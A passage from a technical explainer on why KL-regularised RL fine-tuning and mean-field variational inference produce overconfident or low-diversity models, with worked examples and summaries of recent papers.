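Another of Minka's examples shows how reverse KL can produce false certainty. A variable x equals 1 with probability 0.75 and otherwise 0, and y is a copy of x. The fit uses the mean-field approximation, a variational family that treats all variables as independent:

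| x, y | Posterior | Forward-KL fit | Reverse-KL fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0.1875 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 0.1875 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0.75 | 0.5625 | 1 |

The forward-KL fit gets each variable's own probability right, but it gives 37.5% probability to combinations that never occur. The reverse-KL fit gives those combinations zero probability, which independent variables can do only if each is constant. Adding y to the model therefore raises the reported probability of x = 1 from 75% to 100%, even though y provides no evidence about x, and anyone who relied on that figure would be wrong a quarter of the time.

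To test predictions directly, Minka also fitted a single Gaussian to each of 210 random mixtures of two Gaussians, using several values of α, and compared the fitted probability of a value above zero with the true probability. Forward KL had the smallest average error. Divergences towards the reverse KL end did worse because their fits often put all the probability on one side of zero.

### Two correlated variables

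Separate peaks are not necessary for a fit to be too narrow. The standard example has a single peak: two Gaussian variables with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation 0.9. Their covariance matrix and its inverse are

Σ = [[1, 0.9], [0.9, 1]]

Σ⁻¹ = (1/0.19) × [[1, −0.9], [−0.9, 1]]

where 0.19 = 1 − 0.9² is the determinant of Σ. The diagonal entries of the inverse, 1/0.19 = 5.26, are the marginal precisions. Each is one divided by the variance that a variable still has once the other's value is known. Knowing one variable here cuts the variance of the other from 1 to 0.19.

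A mean-field Gaussian has no correlation, and by symmetry its two variances are the same number v. Its reverse KL to the target is

½ [2v/0.19 − 2 log v + log 0.19 − 2]

The derivative with respect to v is 1/0.19 − 1/v, which is zero at v = 0.19. The forward KL is

½ [2/v + 2 log v − log 0.19 − 2]

Its derivative is 1/v − 1/v², which is zero at v = 1. Forward KL recovers the true variance of each variable, while reverse KL recovers the precision, which makes the variance too small by a factor of more than five. A 95% interval from the reverse-KL fit runs from −0.85 to 0.85, but that range contains only 61% of the true distribution's probability.

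The fit shrinks because it is a circle, while the target is a long, thin ellipse with variance 1.9 along the direction (1, 1) and 0.1 along (1, −1). A circle as wide as the ellipse is long would put much of its probability outside the ellipse, where the target has almost none, and reverse KL penalizes this heavily.

Margossian and Saul (2023), in *The Shrinkage-Delinkage Trade-off*, prove that this happens for every correlated Gaussian target. The reverse-KL fit never overstates a variable's variance, and it understates at least one variance. Its entropy is lower than the target's by exactly the minimised KL, which is 0.83 nats in the example.

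The shortfalls in variance and entropy can differ greatly in size. With 100 variables that all have correlation 0.9 with one another, each fitted variance is 0.10, a tenth of the true variance, yet the entropy per variable is only 0.03 nats too low, compared with 0.42 nats in the two-variable case. Ignoring the correlations raises the fit's entropy, which nearly cancels the reduction caused by the narrow variances. Measuring entropy alone would therefore miss most of the overconfidence about individual variables.

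### Overconfidence in time series

Mean-field fits are poorly suited to time series because successive values are often strongly correlated. Turner, Berkes and Sahani (2008) studied an example in *Two problems with variational expectation maximisation for time-series models*, an early version of a book chapter by Turner and Sahani (2011). In their model, each hidden value is λ times the previous value plus random noise with variance σ². Over a long run, the values have variance σ²/(1 − λ²).

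For two successive values, the ratio of fitted to true variance is 1 − λ², which gives the 0.19 above when λ = 0.9. In a longer series, a value has neighbours on both sides, and its fitted variance before any observations is σ²/(1 + λ²). This is 10.5% of the true variance at λ = 0.9 and 1.0% at λ = 0.99.

In this calculation, the mean-field method updates one value at a time, using only the current averages of its neighbours. It treats those averages as known values, so it ignores the neighbours' uncertainty. Turner and colleagues call the resulting tendency towards narrow fits "compactness". They point out that stronger correlation makes the assumption of independence worse and the fit narrower. A good approximation would have more uncertainty where it is less accurate.

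### No independent fit gets every measure right

A better divergence can't remove all of these errors. *Variational Inference for Uncertainty Quantification* (Margossian, Pillaud-Vivien and Saul, 2024) proves that when the target's variables are correlated, a fit with independent variables can match at most one of the marginal variances, the marginal precisions and the generalised variance. The generalised variance is the determinant of the covariance matrix, and for a Gaussian it determines the entropy. The theorem holds for any choice of divergence, and for non-Gaussian targets too.

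For Gaussian targets and fits, a second theorem ranks the divergences by the variances they produce. The Rényi divergences in the ranking are Minka's α-divergences with α between 0 and 1, and the score-based divergences compare the slopes of the two log densities. In the example with correlation 0.9, the ranking looks like this:

| Divergence | Fitted variance | What the fit matches |
|---|---|---|
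| Reverse score-based | 0.105 | None of the three |
| Reverse KL | 0.19 | Precisions (5.26) |
| Rényi, α = ½ | 0.436 | Generalised variance (0.19) |
| Forward KL | 1 | Variances (1) |
| Forward score-based | 1.81 | None of the three |

The forward-KL fit has the right variance for each variable but 0.83 nats too much entropy. The Rényi fit has the right entropy but underestimates each variable's variance. Whether a variational fit is calibrated therefore depends on which measure of uncertainty is used. With three or more strongly correlated variables, the score-based divergences sometimes produce a variance of zero or infinity.

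The ranking is less reliable outside the Gaussian case. Margossian and colleagues tested it on five non-Gaussian targets, including a logistic regression on credit data and a model of stock-market volatility. The predicted order held for entropy on all five targets, but for variance on only two. Margossian and Saul found that reverse KL understated the variances of non-Gaussian targets on average, but not for every variable.

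### Narrow beliefs can give cautious predictions

Most of this theory concerns a model's parameters, but users mostly care about its predictions. *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* (Odgers, Riegler and colleagues, 2026) shows that a fit can underestimate uncertainty about the parameters yet overestimate uncertainty in its predictions.

Their setting is Bayesian linear regression. Suppose a model predicts an output as θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂, where θ₁ and θ₂ are unknown weights. In the prior, the weights are independent and each has variance 1.9. All training inputs lie along the direction (1, −1), so the data provide information only about θ₁ − θ₂, not θ₁ + θ₂. If the data reduce the variance along (1, −1) to 0.1, the posterior over the weights is the correlated Gaussian from before, with variances of 1 and a correlation of 0.9.

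The mean-field fit again gives each weight a variance of 0.19. The variance of a prediction, leaving out the random noise in the output, then depends on the direction of the input:

| Input of length 1 | Exact variance | Mean-field variance | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along (1, −1), as in training | 0.1 | 0.19 | 1.9 |
| Along (1, 1), unlike training | 1.9 | 0.19 | 0.1 |

The fit overstates the variance by 90% on inputs like the training data and gives a tenth of the true variance on inputs at right angles to them. These ratios of fitted to true variance, 1.9 and 0.1, average to 1. Odgers and colleagues prove that this holds in general when the average is taken over the principal directions of the exact posterior, so a fit that is too confident along some of these directions must be too cautious along others.

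Their main theorem is that if the prior has the same variance in all directions, the mean-field predictive variance, averaged over the training inputs, is never below the exact one, so the fit is not overconfident on average there. It can still be overconfident on unfamiliar inputs, as it is along (1, 1) in the example, and it is overconfident on average when inputs are equally likely to point in any direction. For such inputs of length 1, the exact variance in the example averages 1 and the fitted variance averages 0.19.

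The reason is that the fit has to mix directions that the data treat very differently. The fitted variance is the harmonic mean of the exact variances along the two directions:

1/0.19 = ½ × 1/0.1 + ½ × 1/1.9

The fitted variance is a harmonic mean of the exact variances in different directions, so it can't fall below the variance in the direction the data covered best. This averaging causes larger errors when the model has more parameters. Suppose a model has 1,024 weights and all the training inputs lie along one diagonal line. If the prior variance is 1.9 and the exact variance along that line is 0.1, the fitted variance there is 1.87, almost as large as before training. Odgers and colleagues found the same in a simulation with 1,024 dimensions, where the mean-field prediction was nearly indistinguishable from the prior.

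They also fitted models with 500 basis functions to several standard regression datasets, for which they could compute the exact posterior. On test data similar to the training data, shrinking the fitted variances, an adjustment known as a cold posterior, brought the mean-field predictions closer to the exact ones. On test data unlike the training data, the best variances were always larger than on similar data, and often larger than the originally fitted ones. The theorems cover only linear regression. For neural networks, the paper includes one small comparison, in which the wider of two networks had wider uncertainty intervals on the same data.

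### When the errors arise

The best fit shows these distortions only when the family is too small to contain the target, a condition that GX-Chen and colleagues stress. In the correlated example, if the fit is allowed to have a correlation, the best value is 0.9 and every error disappears. Wang and Blei (2018), in *Frequentist Consistency of Variational Bayes*, prove a broader version of this result. In many models, the posterior approaches a Gaussian as data accumulate. A reverse-KL fit from the family of all Gaussians then recovers the true mean and covariance, while a mean-field fit stays too narrow. Both fits minimise the same divergence, so the difference comes from the family. Minka advises that when the family fits well, the choice of divergence hardly matters and one may as well use the easiest to compute.

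A family too small to contain the target can still do little harm, depending on how the two differ. In *Mode Collapse of Mean-Field Variational Inference*, Sheng, Wu and González-Sanz (2025) prove that whether a mean-field fit loses a peak depends on the peaks' relative positions. If the target has two peaks that differ only in the first variable, a mean-field fit can keep both, provided each variable may have any distribution, including one with two peaks. If the peaks instead lie on a diagonal, at (−3, −3) and (3, 3), independent variables with two peaks each would also produce peaks at (−3, 3) and (3, −3), where the target has nothing. The best fit then puts most of its probability near one of the true peaks. Sheng and colleagues propose rotating the axes before fitting, which improved coverage in their tests.

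Even with one family and one divergence, the direction of the error can change with the target. Turner, Berkes and Sahani, in *Technical Report for Biases in Variational Learning*, consider a variable that is equally likely to start in either of two states and switches to the other with probability Δ at the next step. In the mean-field fit, the probability ρ of the first state solves

ρ = 1 / [1 + (Δ/(1 − Δ))^(2ρ − 1)]

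An even split, ρ = 0.5, always solves this equation, and when Δ is above about 0.12 it is the only solution. The outcome on either side of that threshold is quite different:

| Chance of switching | Fitted probability of the favoured state | Fitted entropy | True entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.50 | 1.39 | 1.19 |
| 0.05 | 0.92 | 0.54 | 0.89 |

When the state switches often, the variational fit has the right probabilities at each step but too much entropy overall. When the state rarely switches, the fit favours one state at both steps, even though both states are equally likely, and has too little entropy.

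Losing a peak of the posterior can also be harmless. When a Bayesian model sorts data into groups, the group labels are arbitrary, so each peak has copies that differ only in their labels and make identical predictions. Minka notes that reverse KL works well for such models because fitting one peak loses nothing, whereas forward KL also fits the redundant copies.

A sufficiently large family guarantees that the best fit is correct, but not that training will find it. *A theoretical perspective on mode collapse in variational inference* (Soletskyi, Gabrié and Loureiro, 2024) finds that training by gradient descent on mixtures of Gaussians can lose peaks even when the family can represent them all. It identifies two mechanisms, "mean alignment" and "vanishing weight".

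A small calculation shows how a low weight can stall training under reverse KL. Suppose two outcomes are equally likely under p, while q gives them 0.999 and 0.001, and training adjusts a score for each outcome from which a softmax computes the probabilities. *On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions* (2026) gives the gradients for the score of outcome i:

forward KL: q_i − p_i

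reverse KL: q_i × [log(q_i/p_i) − D_KL(q||p)]

For the neglected outcome, the forward KL gradient is −0.499 and the reverse KL gradient is −0.007. Both would raise the outcome's score, but the reverse gradient is about 70 times weaker because it includes the factor q_i. Even though the family contains the exact answer and the optimum is unbiased, training under reverse KL may take a very long time to restore an outcome to which q assigns almost no probability.

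## Is the loss of diversity already in the training target?

Weak gradients matter only if the target distribution is itself diverse. If the target gives nearly all its probability to one output, a policy that loses the others is close to optimal. GX-Chen and colleagues argue that this is usually the case, and that with common settings even a perfect optimiser would produce a repetitive model. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* uses the same formula for the target but concludes that the KL penalty prevents mode collapse, because the target gives every output some probability. The two papers differ over what counts as collapse, since that probability can be extremely small.

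### The odds between two outputs

The sum Z in the formula for the target is the same for every output to a prompt, so it cancels in the ratio of two target probabilities:

log[p\*(y₁)/p\*(y₂)] = log[π₀(y₁)/π₀(y₂)] + [r(y₁) − r(y₂)]/β

Under the target, the odds between two outputs therefore depend only on their odds under the reference model and on their reward gap divided by β. We can use these values to calculate how narrow the target is before training.

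Suppose the reference model gives two outputs the same probability, and their rewards differ by 0.1:

| β | Odds in favour of the better output |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 to 1 |
| 0.1 | 2.7 to 1 |
| 0.01 | 22,000 to 1 |
| 0.001 | 2.7 × 10⁴³ to 1 |

GX-Chen and colleagues describe 0.001 as a commonly used KL weight. At that setting, the odds favor the better output by e^100 to 1, so the slightly worse one practically never appears. Replacing the KL penalty with an entropy bonus has the same effect, because the reward gap is then divided by the bonus's weight. This matters most for RLHF, where a reward model gives continuous scores and two different texts almost never tie.

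If two outputs have equal rewards, the last term of the formula is zero and their odds stay at the reference model's value, whatever β is.

When both the rewards and the reference probabilities differ, β decides which output wins. In one simulation by GX-Chen and colleagues, an output with reward 0.75 has a log-probability of −4.05 under the reference model, and an output with reward 1 has −5.95. The reference model thus favours the worse output by 6.7 to 1. The target gives both the same probability when

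β = (1 − 0.75)/(5.95 − 4.05) = 0.132

| β | Odds of the better output to the worse one |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1 to 2.5 |
| 0.15 | 1 to 1.3 |
| 0.132 | Even |
| 0.10 | 1.8 to 1 |
| 0.01 | About 11 billion to 1 |

In the simulation, training at β = 0.15 and at β = 0.10 favored different outputs, as the formula predicts. But the β that makes two outputs equally likely differs from pair to pair, so no single β can balance all the good answers to all prompts.

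### Equal rewards keep the diversity that was there

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026), the published version of the argument, lists low β and equal verifiable rewards among the settings that tend to produce a concentrated target. The claim about low β follows from the first table. Equal rewards produce a concentrated target only if the reference model is already concentrated, because the target is exactly as varied among right answers as the reference model is.

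The disagreement comes from how GX-Chen and colleagues define a multimodal distribution, which is one where every high-reward output has a high probability. A target that splits two right answers 99 to 1 doesn't meet this definition, even if the model had the same split before training. That is a fair criticism of an objective meant to find new solutions, since a rare right answer never becomes more likely relative to a common one. But it doesn't explain why a fine-tuned model gives less varied right answers than the model it started from.

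Pass@k can test this. With an accurate checker and binary rewards, the target is at least as likely as the reference model to give a right answer, so its pass@k is at least as high for every k. For example, if the reference model is right 10% of the time and β is 0.23, the target is right 90% of the time, and pass@4 rises from 34% to 99.99%. If RLVR lowers pass@k on the prompts used in training, the trained policy does not match the target.

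### A forward-KL penalty is not a forward-KL fit

Some developers reverse the direction of the penalty in the hope of keeping more diversity. The policy then maximises

average reward − β × D_KL(reference || policy)

At the optimum, moving a little probability from one output to another must bring no gain. The quantity r(y) + β π₀(y)/π(y) therefore has the same value for every output that the reference model can produce. Calling that value Λ and solving for the policy gives

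π(y) = β π₀(y) / [Λ − r(y)]

Λ lies above the highest reward, at the point where the probabilities sum to one. (This assumes that the reference model can produce at least one output with the highest reward.) The formula replaces the exponential with a fraction, so the forward penalty has a different target. The earlier example had three outputs, with reference probabilities of 0.60, 0.10 and 0.30 for A, B and C and rewards of 0.8, 1 and 0:

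| β | Penalty | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reverse | 0.700 | 0.143 | 0.157 |
| 1 | Forward | 0.677 | 0.146 | 0.178 |
| 0.1 | Reverse | 0.448 | 0.552 | 0.0001 |
| 0.1 | Forward | 0.280 | 0.691 | 0.030 |
| 0.01 | Reverse | 0.00000001 | 1.000 | Almost 0 |
| 0.01 | Forward | 0.030 | 0.967 | 0.003 |

At β = 0.1, the forward penalty favours B over A more strongly than the reverse penalty does, and it leaves 3% of the probability on the bad output. At β = 0.01, both targets concentrate on B, though the forward target still gives A 3%. Two outputs with equal rewards have the same denominator, so their odds again match the reference model's.

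GX-Chen and colleagues also prove that, for rewards in general, the gradient of this objective is not the gradient of a forward KL from any fixed target. A real forward-KL fit to the usual target p\* would train the policy by next-token prediction on samples from p\*. Such samples are hard to draw, but training the model to imitate its own high-reward outputs approximates this. Switching the penalty from reverse to forward KL is a poor test of whether the "mode-seeking" fit causes collapse, because it also changes the target. GX-Chen and colleagues note that this switch may have happened by accident in group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common RLVR algorithm that scores each answer against others sampled for the same prompt. Its developers intended a reverse penalty, but the algorithm may have estimated a forward one.

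### Ones and twos

In *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2026) instead attribute the loss of diversity to how the model is fitted to the target. They argue that reinforcement learning minimises a reverse KL divergence to its target, and that this makes the model concentrate on some of the target's high-probability regions. Choosing between the two explanations requires a task where the target is known.

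GX-Chen and colleagues ran a suitable test, though they use it to support their own account. They asked the open model Qwen2.5-3B to pick 1 or 2 uniformly at random. Either number earned a reward of 1 if the model used the required format, and anything else earned 0. They trained the model with a range of β values and random seeds. Most runs reached a reward close to 1, and all but one ended up giving a single answer. Most of them settled on the number 1, which the base model already favoured.

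Both answers earn the same reward, so the target has the base model's ratio of 1s to 2s at every β. Suppose 80% of the base model's valid answers are 1. The same is then true of the target, which has an entropy of 0.50 nats. A policy that always answers 1 has an entropy of zero, so it does not match the target.

The runs that settled on 2 show that at least part of the collapse in this experiment is inference error, whatever the ratio is. The target can't favour 2 if the base model favours 1. All the runs also started from the same base model, so they had the same target, and runs that always answer 1 and runs that always answer 2 can't both have reached it.

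The target is diverse, but the objective does little to prevent this error. If the target is 80% ones, a policy that always answers 1 has a reverse KL from the target of log(1/0.8), or 0.22. With a β of 0.001, this lowers the penalised reward by only about 0.0002, compared with a reward of 1 for a valid answer.

### Changing the reward to spread the target

GX-Chen and colleagues propose a correction called Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA). The developer sets a threshold above which an output counts as good. Among the good outputs in a batch, the algorithm picks the one with the highest reference probability as an anchor, z. Every good output y then gets a new reward:

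r(z) + β log[π₀(z)/π₀(y)]

The rarer y is under the reference model, the larger its bonus. When this reward is put into the formula for the target, π₀(y) cancels and every good output has the same weight, π₀(z) exp(r(z)/β). Outputs below the threshold keep their original rewards.

In the three-output example, with a threshold of 0.8 and β = 0.1, A is the anchor and keeps its reward of 0.8. B's reward becomes 0.8 + 0.1 × log 6 = 0.98, down from 1. The new target gives A and B 50% each and C about 0.01%. The drawback is that the target no longer reflects that B is better than A.

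On the task of picking 1 or 2, many MARA runs produced policies that gave both answers about equally often and still used the right format. This doesn't show that the old target caused the collapse, because MARA also makes its target easier to hold. When a policy drifts slightly off the target's ratio, the gradient that pulls it back is proportional to the product of the two target probabilities, which is about 25 times larger for an even split than for a split of 99 to 1.

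The chat experiment used Qwen3-1.7B and a subset of WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. A reward model supplied the scores during training, and a different one scored ten answers to each prompt in a separate test set. RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) is an algorithm similar to GRPO:

| Training | Held-out reward | Phrase diversity | Embedding diversity | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
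| None | 1.17 | 0.413 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 0.497 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 0.514 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA, reverse penalty | 1.45 | 0.543 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward penalty | 1.60 | 0.568 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

MARA had the highest held-out rewards and the most varied phrasing. Only the forward version produced clearly more distinct answers than GRPO and RLOO, given standard errors of about 0.25. Ordinary training caused little collapse for MARA to repair, since phrase diversity rose and the number of distinct answers hardly changed. Diversity of meaning, measured by the distance between the answers' embeddings, did fall, and MARA didn't restore it.

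One reason may be that MARA equalises the probabilities of texts rather than ideas. If one idea has a thousand good wordings and another has ten, an even spread over wordings gives the first idea 99% of the probability. A drug discovery test fits this explanation. In one of four comparisons, MARA raised the number of different high-scoring molecules from 6,569 to 6,834, while a count of structurally dissimilar molecules fell from 67 to 59. In the other three comparisons, that count changed by at most one.

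GX-Chen and colleagues point out that MARA also weakens the KL penalty for high-scoring outputs. If a reward model mistakenly gives a strange text a high score, the text's low reference probability no longer counts against it. The higher held-out rewards suggest this did no harm in the chat experiment, but a second reward model may share some of the first one's mistakes.

### Does maximising reward force collapse?

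Ma and colleagues trained without a KL penalty and call overconfidence a structural consequence of training only for accuracy. To prove that every optimal policy collapses, they treat the problem as a linear programme. The possible policies form a simplex, a many-cornered solid in which each corner stands for a policy that always gives the same response. A linear objective always reaches its maximum at some corner, but it may reach it elsewhere too. If a question has four correct responses, the optimal policies fill the face whose corners stand for those four responses. In their appendix, Ma and colleagues show that any distribution over correct responses is optimal, but then they consider only the corners. The objective thus permits collapse without requiring it, and which optimum the policy approaches depends on the course of training.

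Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse that course. In their simplified model, the policy has one adjustable score per outcome, a softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and training follows the gradient of the average reward in tiny steps. The odds between two outcomes then change at the rate

d/dt log(p₁/p₂) = p₁a₁ − p₂a₂

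where a is an outcome's advantage, its reward minus the policy's current average. Two right answers have the same advantage, but the more common one has the larger product and pulls further ahead. Sinha and colleagues conclude that collapse is inevitable and exponential, and that KL penalties and entropy bonuses only soften it.

The drift is real, but a small calculation shows that it is slower than they suggest. Suppose a policy gives two right answers 30% and 20% and is wrong the other half of the time:

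| Share of wrong answers | Split between the right answers |
|---|---|
| 50% | 60 to 40 |
| 1% | 83 to 17 |
| 0.01% | 97 to 3 |

The advantage of a right answer equals the share of wrong answers, so the drift slows as the policy improves. Cutting that share from 1% to 0.01% takes about eighty times as long as cutting it from 50% to 1%. Given unlimited time, this idealised training would end at Ma and colleagues' corner, even though that corner is only one of many optima.

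The proof by Sinha and colleagues contains no KL penalty, so it doesn't support their claim that collapse happens with or without one. With the penalty, the effective reward is r(y) − β log[π(y)/π₀(y)], which falls as an outcome becomes more common, so the drift stops at the target. A tiny β makes the penalty weak, which may be why the models that had to pick 1 or 2 collapsed despite it.

A grid experiment in the same paper suggests that training can lose more diversity than its target calls for. A simulated agent can reach outcome A by 35 paths and outcome B by 7, and both outcomes earn the same reward. With an entropy bonus that treats all paths alike, the target puts 35/42, or 83%, of the probability on A. GRPO with an entropy bonus ended with nearly 100% on A, although it had found both outcomes early in training.

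Sinha and colleagues' remedy, inverse probability scaling, divides each outcome's reward by its current probability, which the algorithm treats as a fixed number when it computes the gradient. The score of outcome i then changes at the rate

r_i − p_i × (sum of all rewards)

The change stops when each outcome's probability is proportional to its reward. Its rate is the sum of the rewards times the gap between that final probability and the current one, which is the forward-KL gradient from the previous section multiplied by a constant. Inverse probability scaling is therefore a forward-KL fit to a new target. Because it changes both the target and the direction of the fit, its success can't show which of them caused the collapse.

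In language-model tests, Sinha and colleagues trained Gemma-3 4B on puzzles with many valid solutions and measured the share of solutions that appeared among its samples:

| Puzzle | GRPO | With inverse probability scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs | 16.0% | 43.9% |
| 3D structures | 31.6% | 90.0% |
| Boolean expressions | 9.5% | 60.7% |

These gains are large, but the comparison leaves out the untrained model, so GRPO's low scores may partly reflect solutions that the model rarely produced even before training. The correction's results also depend heavily on its settings. The 43.9% for causal graphs is the best of fifteen combinations, and groups of four samples give only 17.6%.

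The method estimates probabilities by counting how often each outcome occurs within a group of samples. If every sample is a different text, every count is one and the correction has no effect, so the method needs a rule for deciding when two texts have the same outcome. Graded rewards cause another problem. If there are ten excellent outcomes with reward 1 and a thousand poor ones with reward 0.1, a target proportional to reward puts 91% of its probability on the poor ones.

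### Majority opinions

A narrow target in preference training can misrepresent the people whose judgements the model learns from. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that the KL penalty causes preference training to overweight majority opinions. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case, in which minority preferences almost disappear.

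Suppose 60% of raters prefer answer 1 to answer 2. A Bradley-Terry reward model that fits these choices gives answer 1 a reward advantage of log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. The target multiplies the reference odds by 1.5 to the power 1/β:

| β | Answer 1's share if the reference model is even | Answer 1's share if the reference model leans 80 to 20 towards it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 86% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 90% |
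| 0.1 | 98% | 99.6% |

At β = 0.1, a policy that reaches its target gives the majority's answer at least 98% of the time, even though four in ten raters preferred the other answer. Even at β = 1, the target overstates the majority's share if the reference model already favors the majority's answer. DPO has the same target, so this account predicts the same distortion in DPO.

Slocum and colleagues propose separate weights for the two parts of the KL penalty, the entropy bonus and the term that favours the reference model's likely texts (the cross-entropy term). Ordinary training weights both by β. The new objective is

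average reward + α H(π) + β Σ π(y) log π₀(y)

Its target is proportional to

π₀(y)^(β/α) exp(r(y)/α)

GX-Chen and colleagues derive the same result in different notation. When α equals β, the target is the usual one. A larger α flattens it, because the new target is the usual one raised to the power β/α and rescaled. This resembles sampling at a higher temperature, except that it flattens the distribution over whole texts rather than each token's distribution separately.

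With β = 0.1 and α = 1, answer 1's share in the bottom right cell of the table falls from 99.6% to 63%. Dropping the cross-entropy term while keeping α = 1 makes the share exactly 60%, whatever probabilities the reference model assigns. This is the preference matching that Xiao and colleagues propose.

Matching the raters in this way is a sensible goal for questions of taste or opinion. It doesn't ensure calibration on questions of fact, where 60% of raters may prefer a wrong answer.

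A small β/α also weakens the reference model's protection against bad text. Suppose the reference model makes a garbled sentence 10²⁰ times less likely than a good one. With β/α = 0.1, the garbled sentence is only 100 times less likely before the reward is taken into account. Garbled sentences vastly outnumber good ones, so excluding them would depend almost entirely on the reward.

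## When does training miss its target, and does that cause overconfidence?

The models that learned to answer only 1 or only 2 missed a target that allowed both. Variational inference theory can explain such a miss when the variational family is too small to contain the target. In fine-tuning, the family is the set of policies the network can reach by changing its weights.

### Can a language model represent its target?

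A mean-field family treats tokens as independent, so it could keep both "New York" and "Los Angeles" as answers only by also producing "New Angeles" and "Los York". A language model avoids this because each token depends on the earlier ones. In principle, it can represent any distribution over texts of limited length, including the target, however many modes the target has.

The right next-token probabilities can still be hard to compute. *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models* (2025) describes the target as an energy-based model, which scores whole texts and then divides by a sum over all of them. Language models instead normalise their probabilities one token at a time, a contrast that *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Based Sequential Models* (2019) had already drawn. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in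 Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, spell out the consequence. To sample from the target token by token, a model needs

p\*(next token | text so far) ∝ π₀(next token | text so far) × V(text so far, next token)

where V is the average of exp(reward/β) over all the ways the reference model might continue.

Suppose the reference model starts half of its solutions to an equation by factoring and half by expanding, and gets the right answer in 40% of the solutions that start with factoring and 10% of those that start with expanding. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and β = 0.1, V is four times as large for factoring as for expanding, so the target starts with factoring 80% of the time. A policy can match this only if the network predicts the two success rates before the solution begins.

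Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a fine-tuning method, shrinks the family further. It freezes the original weights and adds to each weight matrix the product of two thin matrices. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a rank of 16 leaves 131,072 adjustable numbers instead of 16.8 million. Some targets will lie outside such a family. But because each token still depends on the earlier ones, we can't use the theorems about mean-field fits to determine how large the error is, or even whether it makes the policy too narrow.

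### Learning only from the policy's own samples

Training can also miss a target that the network can represent. If an answer has a probability of 1% under the current policy, a group of eight samples leaves it out 92% of the time. When that happens, training can't reinforce the answer and may make it rarer by reinforcing others. On average, the few groups that contain the answer offset this loss, but only until the answer becomes so rare that it is never sampled.

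Chance can narrow a policy among equally good answers. Suppose two right answers have a probability of 50% each, every right answer earns a reward of 1, and the algorithm reinforces whichever one it samples. With a step size of one, the first answer sampled rises to 73%. The next step raises it to 82% with probability 0.73 or lowers it to 39% with probability 0.27. The average change in the gap between the two answers' scores is zero, so the updates don't, on average, restore the balance, and the random steps tend to move the policy towards one answer or the other. Different runs can end on different answers, as they did in the 1-or-2 experiment.

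*Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this result. Without a KL penalty, a policy that already gives only right answers moves, on average, further from an even spread over them at every step. The proof assumes the algorithm subtracts no baseline from the reward. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so it makes no update when every answer in a group is right, and this drift stops once the policy makes no mistakes.

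Their experiments trained a one-layer transformer to find paths through a random graph with 100 nodes. Without a KL penalty, it reached 100% accuracy on the training pairs and stayed there, while the number of different correct paths among 100 samples kept falling until one path per pair remained. Adding the penalty preserved more paths but lowered training accuracy. According to the theory, training with the penalty can still have stable points where some options have zero probability and the rest follow a formula like the target's, so the penalty doesn't guarantee that a lost option comes back.

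The network was not too small for a varied policy. When Wang and colleagues trained the same kind of network with Q-learning, which teaches it to predict the value of each possible next step, it kept many correct paths. (Q-learning also received feedback on every step, so the comparison doesn't isolate the update rule.)

*Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation*, a blog post, attributes mode collapse to the update rule. In its toy example, a model completes "We had a" with either "wedding", for a reward of 1, or "party", for a reward of 0.5. The algorithm's estimate of the usual reward drops after every "party", so the next "wedding" again exceeds the estimate, and its probability climbs towards 100%. But the example has no KL penalty, so always answering "wedding" is the optimum and training has not missed its target. The post's alternative rule stops at about 62% for "wedding",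 which is the usual KL-penalised target at β = 1, so the rule changes the target. One commenter blamed the fixed learning rate and poor exploration instead, and according to a footnote, the post's main author now considers RLHF less responsible for mode collapse than before.

### Clipped updates

Random rewards offer a cleaner test. If a coin flip decides each reward, all answers have the same average reward. The target is then the reference model if training includes a KL penalty, and every policy is equally good if it doesn't. Neither objective favors lower entropy.

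*Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) ran this test with GRPO and found that entropy fell in Qwen, Llama and Olmo models. It also fell with a KL penalty added. The paper traces the fall to clipping. PPO and GRPO reuse each batch of samples for several updates, and clipping stops them from pushing a sampled token's probability further up or down once it has changed by a set fraction, commonly 20%.

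The upper limit mostly restricts increases in the probability of unlikely tokens, which lowers entropy. It rarely affects likely tokens, since a 20% increase would take a token at 90%, for example, to an impossible 108%. The lower limit mostly prevents further cuts to the probability of unlikely tokens, which raises entropy. With both limits at 20%, the upper one had the larger effect.

This account depends on how language models distribute probability. In one Qwen model, the most likely token had at least 90% of the probability at 78% of positions before training and at 92% of positions after 360 steps. When Park and colleagues repeated the test on a network with random weights, which gave all tokens about the same probability, entropy barely changed.

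Clipping also reduces diversity when the rewards are real. Removing the upper clipping limit while training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on mathematics raised average pass@32 on four benchmarks from 53.5% to 58.5%, while the average accuracy of single samples hardly changed (38.0% and 38.2%). Entropy still fell during training without the upper limit, so clipping explains only part of the loss of diversity. That part is an inference error, but it doesn't come from the mode-seeking bias of reverse KL, because changing the clipping limits reduces it without changing the divergence.

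### Stopping early

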